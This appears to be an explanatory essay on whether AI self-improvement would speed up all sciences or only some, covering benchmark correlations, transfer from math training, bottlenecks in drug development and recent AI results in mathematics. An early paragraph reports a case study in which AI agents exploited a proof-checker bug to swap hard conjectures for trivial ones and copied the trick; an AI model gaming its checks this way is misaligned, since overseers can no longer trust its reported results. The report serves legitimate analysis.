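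So AI research itself requires both narrow and broad abilities. An AI trained only on the parts a computer can mark might still choose experiments badly, which could stall its self-improvement. If it learned to choose them well, it would have gained some of the judgement that other sciences need. Both possibilities make a long acceleration in AI research alone somewhat less likely.

Automatic scores can also reward the wrong thing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. A model trained on scores like these gets better at exploiting the checker.

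### Do all abilities rise together?

Many people in the field doubt that the distinction between narrow and broad improvement matters much. One researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that recursive self-improvement "improves all capabilities across the board". Another said that a model that is really good at coding is already close to being very good at machine-learning research, and 17 of the 25 researchers described a similar progression. But coding is a large part of machine-learning research, so skill at coding carries over to that field much more easily than to medicine.

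Benchmark scores offer some evidence that AI models have a general ability. Epoch AI checked how similarly 15 benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that equals 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests. It was not much lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test.

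Some of this agreement between benchmarks reflects the passage of time. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size predicts vocabulary well because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats a model from 2019 at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to agree for this reason, and one benchmark in the comparison has scores for models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

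A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for the weighted sums of scores that best explain the variation between models. A single sum explained about half of it. Every benchmark counted positively towards that sum, and the weights were fairly even, so it looks like a measure of general capability. The next-best sum explained much less and was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer but comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models, which explains the title. The analysis filled in missing scores using similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than they are.

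Epoch AI offers two explanations for why models' scores on different tasks tend to rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers do the work for each. AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person and could do nothing else, fits the contingent explanation. The early success of language models seems to fit the deep one better, because training them to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialized systems at many language tasks.

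Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not automatically make its models good at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests that companies' spending on specialized training data for individual industries may be stronger evidence, but companies might buy those data even if skills transferred well.

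Claude models still do better at software engineering than their general scores imply, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). Their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of their general scores, while earlier models had larger gaps.

Domain-specific scores can't show whether a narrow acceleration has begun. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales the scores for every domain to the same level as the general index. A model can therefore look strong in mathematics compared with other models, but the scores don't show whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in other domains.

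The word "general" also causes some confusion here. In psychology, "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. A model that can do a thousand tasks because its developer trained it on each one needn't have any general intelligence in that sense. Studies that looked for it in language models have disagreed. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two from 2023, one that found a single general factor and another that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes the disagreement partly to test sets that are too narrow, and notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set for people.

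Even with better test sets, these correlations might not hold in a partial singularity. They come from models whose developers were mostly trying to improve many things at once, whereas a partial singularity would improve one kind of skill very quickly. To find out how that affects other skills, researchers would need to train a model on one subject and test it on others.

### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

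Researchers have tried this mainly with mathematics. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 publicly available models with high mathematics scores, using an index that is positive if a model's gains carried over to other tasks and negative if it got worse at them. The index was positive for some models and negative for others. But the models also differed in ways other than their mathematics training, so it is hard to know what caused the difference.

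In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), two small models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics did as well as before, or slightly better, on a test of general reasoning and a test of programming. This is weak evidence that gains in one subject carry over to others, because both tests are closely related to mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues cast a wider net. They trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained another copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They then tested the models on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. These are some of the results, in percent:

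| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after mathematics | Qwen after mathematics and code | Gemma before | Gemma after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
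| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

After training on mathematics, Qwen did better on 8 of the 14 other benchmarks and worse on 6. Gemma did better on 4 and worse on 10, but it hardly improved at mathematics, so it had little gain to carry over. Qwen's results are therefore more informative. Qwen's planning score rose by 12 points without any planning problems in the training, which is hard to explain if every skill needs separate work. Adding programming problems also raised its mathematics score.

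Qwen's score in competition mathematics more than doubled, but its score on healthcare exams, the result closest to medicine, rose by less than one point. The healthcare test may understate the benefit, because Cheng and colleagues scored the model by how likely it found each answer, without letting it reason first. But practising mathematics won't teach a model medical facts it lacks, such as which drugs interact.

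Some of the losses don't show that a model lost any ability. One tool-use problem required a single request for facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made the request and stopped. After training, it made the same correct request but then simulated further interaction and repeated the request, so the answer counted as wrong. A developer could probably fix an error like that with little work.

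Cheng and colleagues also trained each model on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger model. This was by far the best method for improving Qwen's mathematics, raising its AIME score from 14.3 to 63.0, but it also did the most damage to other skills. Qwen's programming score fell from 29.4 to 18.8 and its tool-use score from 30.9 to 4.1, although its score on graduate-level science rose by almost 14 points. A developer who cared only about mathematics would have chosen this method and ended up with a model with very uneven skills. The same could happen in a loop that selects only for skill at AI research.

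Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's answers before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, with each version answering each of 240 questions 16 times. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24. On one programming question, 8 of the 16 original answers used an efficient method to search a sorted list, and after training all 16 did. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model prefers. This helps in another subject if the preferred strategies also work there, and hurts if the model becomes less likely to use the strategies that subject needs. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in the original model's answers to the same question, but the original model may well have been capable of those methods, since it answered each question only 16 times.

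If this explanation is right, training on mathematics should help an AI calculate a dose, but might not help it interpret a patient's vague account of a pain. The training might even narrow the range of problems the AI can solve. On AIME 2024, training doubled the share of problems that Qwen solved on a single attempt. But when Qwen had 1,024 attempts at each problem, training reduced the share it solved at least once from 90 to 83 percent. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that Qwen had rarely managed before training, that share rose from 34 to 51 percent.

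These models are small and were trained briefly, while the leading companies train much larger ones on a far wider range of tasks. Skills may carry over better at that scale. If they don't, an AI's broad capabilities will keep up only as long as someone pays for training in each subject. Epoch AI thinks developers have the resources to keep doing this. But they would have to pay for new data in each subject, and a loop that made algorithms improve ten times as fast would not make the data arrive ten times as fast.

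### Could a narrow system find a better way to learn?

An AI that is good only at AI research might still get around the shortage of medical data by inventing an algorithm that needs less of it. The earlier formula did not allow for this because it kept the value of the data fixed. If better algorithms instead make the same records more useful, so that $D$ is $10\sqrt{A}$, then raising $A$ from 100 to 10,000 lifts medical ability about 18-fold, compared with 10 percent before, and medical ability no longer has a ceiling.

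Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system aimed only at raising its benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while people use them. Narrow progress could then quickly become broad, through the indirect route from AI research to other skills that Chalmers allowed for. But Cunningham and colleagues also think it plausible that AI will be good at concrete improvements that benchmarks can capture and much worse at major breakthroughs of this kind.

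The history of AI doesn't settle how far better algorithms can replace data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others arguing that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the available data, which would favour the optimistic version of the formula. They also cite an essay by Beren Millidge arguing that most of what people count as algorithmic progress is really better data. If Millidge is right, much of the progress in AI research will not help medicine until someone collects better medical data.

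*From AGI to ASI*, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of self-improvement that help separate progress in AI research from progress in other subjects. "Genetic" self-improvement changes an AI's code and design, which affects how well it can turn data into ability. "Memetic" self-improvement works through reusable products of AI work, such as proofs, software tools and simulators, and affects what an AI can do. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go with one fixed design by training on games it generated itself. The learning method was general, but it still needed each game's rules and a clear winner. Similarly, a narrow AI could improve the design of a future medical AI without knowing any medicine, but the medical AI would still need something medical to learn from.

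Genewein and colleagues report that researchers already use automated methods to search for better learning rules and network designs. They regard a paradigm shift as nearly impossible to predict, but say it might bring large gains in data efficiency. Their main worry about self-improvement is how to evaluate it. Nobody has designed a practical test of general ability that works beyond the human level, let alone one that gives feedback fast enough to steer the process. A self-improvement loop that keeps whichever system scores best on mathematics and code will keep a more general learner only if its generality also raises those scores. Generality might raise them if, for example, the tests include unfamiliar kinds of programming problem, but the loop could just as easily select a specialist.

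Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possible "abstraction barrier", which is that today's models learn mostly from human writing and so may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. They think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on just as much text, but only on science from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but no scholar of the time could have done so either, and people needed centuries of observation and argument to get there. The thought experiment may show only that new concepts need new observations, which an AI could also make.

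The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were similarly divided. One professor saw AI research as an enormous search through design choices, which an AI could carry out with enough compute, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A PhD student disagreed, because nobody can reliably recognize a paradigm-shifting idea before it has changed the field. The professor's search could still find a better learning method by accident if a quick test showed its benefits, but it would probably discard a method whose benefits appeared only after months of work in an unfamiliar subject.

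Even a very efficient learner would need data. An AI that could master a disease from a hundred patients' records rather than a million would be a huge advance, but it would still need those hundred, and no patient records exist for a drug that nobody has taken yet.

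## If an AI understood every subject, what would still hold some of them back?

If an AI overcame the shortage of data and reached at least expert level in every subject, from topology to oncology, it could read every paper, propose good hypotheses and design sensible experiments. Some research would still be slow, because thinking is only part of the work.

How slow depends on the share of a project's time that goes on thinking. Call that share $s$, and suppose that AI makes the thinking $k$ times faster while everything else takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes $(1-s)+s/k$, so it speeds up by a factor of

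$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it. If thinking takes up 30 percent of a project and AI does it ten times faster, the project speeds up only 1.37 times. Even if the thinking were instant, the project would speed up only 1.43 times, because the other 70 percent of the work remains. If thinking takes up 95 percent and AI does it a hundred times faster, the project speeds up about 17 times.

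These shares are illustrative, and small errors in them matter much more at the top of the range. If thinking becomes a hundred times faster, raising $s$ from 0.95 to 0.99 triples the gain, from 17 to 50, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.34 increases the gain only from 1.42 to 1.51.

### Where a drug's twelve years go

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) describes how researchers develop a new cancer drug. They identify a mutation that drives the cancer and work out the affected protein's structure and function. They look for a compound that disrupts the process strongly enough without bad side effects, then test it in cells, animals and finally people.

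Drugs commonly take ten to fifteen years to get through all this. The table gives a schedule for an imaginary drug, with the years in round numbers. The split between thinking and everything else is a guess.

| Step | Years | Of which thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a biological target | 2 | 1.2 |
| Designing and refining a compound | 2 | 1.2 |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1 | 0.3 |
| Small trial for safety | 1 | 0.1 |
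| Medium trial for dose and effect | 2 | 0.2 |
| Large trial | 3 | 0.3 |
| Regulatory review | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 12 | 3.6 |

Thinking makes up 30 percent of the total, as in the first example. An AI that thought ten times faster would deliver the drug in 8.8 years, and one that thought instantly would need 8.4. Doctors would spend 5.4 of those 8.4 years recruiting patients, treating them and waiting to see what happens.

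Real projects are messier than this, because teams overlap some steps, repeat others and often wait for money. Benjamin Jones doesn't give measured shares for drugs, materials or mathematics either, but he suggests getting them by breaking the research into tasks and comparing people and AI on each. He points to PaperBench, which splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 gradable tasks. The best AI at the time managed 21 percent of them. That figure is now old, and replicating a paper on a computer is very different from testing a drug, but the same method could work for a laboratory.

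### Weak links

Economists have studied the same problem for whole economies. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that essential tasks that are hard to automate can hold back growth, however well machines do the rest. But they found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold everything back "weak links". A desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

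Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much this has mattered. They estimated that if American businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving at the historical rate, 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines would have helped little because the remaining tasks would still have needed people, who improve slowly.

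Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future vary widely. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. That can't happen, but it shows how fast the model accelerates once the last weak links disappear. Both results depend on a measurement they call "heroic," in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year.

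Benjamin Jones applies the idea to research itself. Machines, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending, and people for the rest. If the machines, materials and buildings became infinitely productive, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5. His model gives 2.25, because the laboratory could then spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks and do those 1.5 times faster too. This extra gain is only possible where more money speeds up the remaining tasks. A company can recruit patients faster by paying more hospitals, but measuring five-year survival still takes five years.

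He then assumes that AI can improve only half of the non-labour tasks, because a smarter AI doesn't make an old centrifuge work better. This lowers the gain from 2.25 to 1.44.

The gains become much larger when AI also takes over tasks from human researchers. If it took over a quarter of those tasks and did them infinitely well, progress would be at most four times as fast. If it took over 90 percent, progress would be at most 225 times as fast. So an AI that is good at nearly every task could speed up a subject more than one that is extremely good at only a few.

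All of these numbers depend on the assumption that a strong task can make up for a weak one only up to a point. In support, Benjamin Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found bottlenecks in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields it covered. In the median field, the bottlenecks were about as strong as in Amdahl's law. But the study compared combinations of people, and nobody knows whether combinations of people and AI behave the same way.

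Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Charles Jones relies on a fixed set of tasks and on a century in which automation advanced by about 2 percent a year. A sufficiently general AI could take over many tasks at once. This is a good objection to the slow timetable, especially for an AI that already understands every subject, but a weaker one to the idea of weak links, because the tasks that take longest in medicine do so for reasons that have little to do with who performs them.

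### A million researchers at once

An AI company could also run a very large number of artificial researchers. Even if each one is no faster than a person, a million of them might finish the work sooner.

Ho and Whitfill's point about AI research applies here too. Even an unlimited number of researchers would have to wait for the results of one experiment before planning the next. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds this limit to the standard model of research.

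He adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology, which covers whatever lets researchers divide up a problem, work on the parts at the same time and put the results back together. Whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology, sets the pace of research. If the available tools let 10,000 researchers work usefully on a problem, another 990,000 add nothing until the tools improve.

What happens after full automation depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep pace with the growing supply of researchers, the standard predictions hold. If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still expects a technological explosion, but he thinks the usual evidence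 is little help in predicting when. Researchers have barely studied how fast these tools improve.

AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy starts with everything the others know, and it can read their experiment logs without years of training. But copies also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

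Some early evidence suggests that extra copies of an AI add less than one might hope. *Does AI speed up research?*, an essay on the Future Economics Substack, estimates that in March 2026 AI agents could improve the best existing algorithms by about as much as a professional could in a week. Running the agents twice produced less than two weeks' worth of improvement, because they tended to find the same easy gains.

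The number of researchers matters less for a single drug than for medicine as a whole. A thousand teams could study a thousand diseases at once. But a team with a new heart drug can't sensibly choose the dose for its large trial until its medium-sized trial has finished, and the other teams can't help with that.

### Amodei's forecast for biology

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, considered many of the same limits and was still very optimistic. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asked how much extra intelligence would help with a given task and what would get in the way.

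Amodei named five limits on progress. The outside world moves at its own speed; cells and animals, for example, take time to grow. Some subjects lack data: particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a brilliant mind could not predict them much better than today's computers do. People impose limits through laws, ethics and habit, and clinical trials are partly such a limit. Finally, the laws of physics rule some things out.

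Amodei still predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after the "country of geniuses" exists. He also thought it implausible that such an AI would add very little, since he could think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make drastic progress.

Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold acceleration, and Benjamin Jones calculates what that would take. In Jones's main example, AI must take over roughly half of human researchers' tasks for this to be possible, no matter how intelligent the AI is. If AI takes over 60 percent of the tasks, research machines must also become about 100 times as productive. At 80 percent, a tenfold improvement in the machines is enough. Amodei's forecast could therefore come true without complete automation, but not if people must still do most of a biologist's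 work at the lab bench.

Economists' estimates are mostly lower. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, call Amodei's scenario highly optimistic and expect human judgement to remain important, particularly where data are scarce. They would consider a rise in long-run economic growth from 2 to 4 percent a year transformational. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* replies to Amodei that ideas from a country of geniuses would still face barriers to their use. Others think Amodei was too cautious. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of his essay doubted that anyone could be confident that his bottlenecks can't be bypassed, since AI would apply more intellectual labour to each than civilization has spent on any topic so far.

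In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei keeps his idea of powerful AI but turns to the different worry of whether political and social systems are mature enough to handle it.

### Which delays could give way?

Amdahl's law leaves out something important. It treats the experiments as fixed, whereas better thinking might change which experiments people run, and how many.

Most drugs that enter human trials fail. Suppose a drug has a 50 percent chance of aiming at the right target, a 40 percent chance of working on that target in people, and a 50 percent chance of being safe enough. Its overall chance of success would then be 10 percent, which is close to the historical average. If AI raised the first chance to 90 percent and the second to 70 percent, the drug's chance of success would rise to about 32 percent. Companies would get about three times as many useful drugs from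 the same number of trials, even if every trial took as long as before.

The times of successive steps add up, so the slowest step limits the total, but chances of success multiply, so improving any of them improves the overall chance. In their model of science, Agrawal and colleagues multiply together a team's productivity at asking questions, having ideas, designing experiments and testing. A tenfold gain in design then produces ten times as much science, even if testing doesn't improve. This overstates the gain in a subject where tests take years, but Amdahl's law understates it in one where most tests are wasted. Even there, if one drug in ten now succeeds, better choices can raise the success rate at most tenfold.

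A more effective drug can also shorten its own trial, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. If a three-year trial spends 20 months enrolling patients and 16 months following the last of them, such a drug might cut enrolment to five months, but follow-up would still take 16, so the whole trial would take 21 months.

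A drug's safety is harder to test quickly. If none of 3,000 patients has a serious reaction, doctors can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. With 300 patients, they could say only that it is below about 1 in 100. An AI could not change this arithmetic by designing the trial better, though if it understood the drug's chemistry, it might give doctors other reasons to expect the drug to be safe.

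Simulation could replace some experiments entirely. Jones and Tonetti distinguish a task from the procedure for doing it. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but they have gone from manual labour to an ox and plough to a tractor guided by satellite. Similarly, researchers will always need to find out whether a compound damages the liver, but they might do it with a simulated liver instead of a rat. It is hard to know when to trust the simulation, though. To check whether a model correctly predicts a drug's effects after ten years, someone needs ten years of results. Old trials can supply these for drugs that resemble existing ones, but they are much less help with a new kind of treatment.

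Robotic laboratories would help with bench work. A robot that runs all week works about four times as many hours as a person on a 40-hour week, and a company can buy more robots. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that the most reliable route to very rapid economic growth is machines that can build more machines, and that automating research alone has less certain effects. If robots could build laboratories, the number of experiments might grow very quickly. But each experiment would still have a minimum length, since cells that divide once a day, for example, would not divide any faster.

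Regulatory delays can be easier to shorten than biological ones. The first COVID-19 vaccines went from design to emergency authorization in less than a year, partly because companies overlapped their trials and started manufacturing before they had the results. The disease was also so widespread that a trial could quickly collect enough infections to compare the vaccine with a placebo. In a trial of a drug to prevent dementia, researchers would have to wait much longer for enough people to fall ill, even with equally helpful regulators.

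If all of this went fairly well for the imaginary drug, thinking would become ten times faster, robots and simulation would cut the time for the rest of the laboratory work to a third, and better drugs and willing regulators would halve the time spent on trials and review. The twelve years would shrink to about 4.2, an almost threefold speed-up. If companies kept the same number of trials running at once and their success rate tripled, they would also bring about six times as many drugs to market each year.

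Amodei's forecast requires more than that. In 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress, researchers could complete four to eight twelve-year rounds of drug development, using what they learned from patients in each round to design the next generation of drugs. In ten years they could complete only two rounds of 4.2 years. Discoveries that build on long human trials would therefore arrive too slowly, and most of the compressed progress would have to come from elsewhere.

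Amodei believes that the biggest advances in biology come from a small number of general tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as gene editing. Researchers can show in a dish within weeks that a gene editor cuts DNA in the right place, and then use it to build the next tool. A tenfold acceleration therefore seems more plausible for laboratory biology than for medicine, where even discoveries made quickly could have to wait for trials.

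### Subjects by their slowest step

With thinking out of the way, the subjects separate roughly by what researchers have to wait for. The times here are orders of magnitude.

| What researchers wait for | Subjects | Usual wait | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to check the reasoning | Pure mathematics, theoretical computer science | Minutes to years | Proofs that a computer can check |
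| A computation | Software, much of AI research | Seconds to months | Faster chips, smaller tests |
| A sample or a cell culture | Chemistry, materials, laboratory biology | Hours to months | Robots, simulation |
| An instrument | Particle physics, astronomy | Years to decades | Faster construction, better use of old data |
| A patient's body | Drug development, nutrition, ageing | Months to decades | Early signs of benefit or harm |
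| A society | Education, economic policy | Years to decades | Small pilots, natural experiments |

Mathematics would gain the most because its delays come almost entirely from thinking. A difficult proof can take years to find and then a long time to referee. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof write proofs in a language that a program can check, which removes much of the delay in refereeing.

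Research on existing records would speed up almost as much, though people may not be able to check the results as fast as an AI produces them. *The 100x Research Institution*, an essay on the Free Systems Substack, describes how Claude replicated and extended a study of voting by mail in under an hour, for about ten dollars. The original study had taken months, and a trained researcher then needed several days to verify Claude's version.

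Economics therefore belongs in two places. An AI could analyse every past change in the minimum wage in an afternoon, but nobody can observe the ten-year effects of a new one until ten years have passed. Materials science is similarly split. Simulation might pick out the most promising new battery materials, and a robot might make and measure one within a day, but the manufacturer still has to find out whether the battery works after ten years in a car. Engineers can speed up part of that test with heat and rapid charging, as long as the battery wears out the same way under those conditions as it does on the road.

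## What has AI changed so far, subject by subject?

If the slowest step decides how much a subject gains, AI should by now have changed mathematics and software the most and medicine the least. By late 2026 that was broadly true, but the size of the change depends heavily on whether one counts the tasks AI has done, the results people have published with it, or the results that changed what other researchers in the field did next. These are worth separating because a subject can have many of one and few of the next.

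### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems with known answers, so a program can mark an AI's attempts. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest group, in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 percent of it. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98.

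Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark in the meantime, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 had shrunk from 50 problems to 43. Those errors may explain some of the early failures, but they can't account for a rise of more than 90 points. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Tier 4 contained at one stage, so it could have trained on them, even by accident. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro don't suggest that it did. That model solved 55 percent of the problems OpenAI couldn't see and 25 percent of those it could, a difference that could be due to chance.

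Open problems are a harder test because nobody knows the answers. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of them, and 652 were still unsolved in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 of them, which Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest. Five AI models each got one attempt at every problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

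The same model scored almost 98 percent on one set of hard problems and 3 percent on another. Part of the gap comes from the Lean requirement. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can lie one unit apart. An OpenAI model settled it in 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive from scratch a deep result that the 18-page version could cite.

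When Epoch AI gave Astra more money and more attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, and less than $6,000 in total, so nearly all the money went on failed attempts. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, but it also made 172 attempts at the problems it never solved. It is hard to tell beforehand which open problems AI can't yet solve, so for now anyone who wants it to settle some has to pay for attempts at many that it can't.

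The number of published results then rose very quickly. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them through OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. The list includes solutions by people, so AI may not deserve credit for all 17. But Bloom had picked only problems whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal, and in August he had estimated that AI had so far solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre.

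Such results change mathematics if other mathematicians can build on them. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI result that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told the magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

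The most famous result so far is harder to classify. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct a day after its release.

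Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer need that assumption. But much other work assumes a broader version, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says he has proved that too, but the certificate covers only the classical one, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

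The proof has changed what mathematicians know but has so far barely changed how they work. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Chilean mathematician Hector Pasten as saying that a correct proof that people understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that are so far only partly connected. The result has no immediate practical use.

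Some mathematicians think the volume of results has become a problem. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space a needle needs to turn around. It also announced a disproof of a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. Three days later, mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London to discuss the future of their subject. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), many complained that AI laboratories were flooding the field with nearly impenetrable papers while keeping other results secret, which risked creating an illusion of progress.

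Even so, mathematics is the subject outside AI research that looks most like the start of a partial singularity. Only sixteen months passed between the 5 percent score and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) takes the unit distance result to show that AI can make highly significant contributions on its own. It also stresses that results differ greatly in importance, so a count of solved problems is a poor measure of how fast the subject is moving.

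### Software

Computers check software too, but much of a program's value depends on what happens after it passes its tests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose results MIT Sloan published in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

If coding activity rose to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times, each release now involves about twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may have gone into better or larger programs, and some is probably waiting for people to review it, combine it with other code or decide whether anybody wants it. The two figures would also fit Amdahl's law if coding had taken up about 36 percent of the time needed for a release and nothing else had sped up.

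Downloads are the closest thing here to a measure of changes in the field, but a crude one. A program that a company writes for its own warehouse gets no downloads, and a security fix that prevents a break-in attracts no new users. People also have limited time to try new programs, so twice as many good ones might not lead to twice as many downloads. The study is good evidence that code is a bad proxy for finished software, but weaker evidence that AI has added little of value.

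Skill at mathematics doesn't automatically bring skill at software engineering. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranked GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

### Physics simulations and weather

Physicists use computers to solve the equations that describe fluids, plasmas and heat. Dozens of papers have claimed that AI solves these equations faster than standard methods, sometimes a million times faster. The physicist Nick McGreivy began using machine learning on these equations in 2019, during his doctoral research. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, he explains what he found when he tried to build on published results that had impressed him.

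The first method McGreivy tried worked on the published examples but failed on slightly different equations. Its inventors had seen similar failures and not reported them, and McGreivy reported his only in a poster at an obscure conference. Four years passed before anyone published a paper about how the method fails. By then the method was enormously popular, and the original paper now has 14,000 citations.

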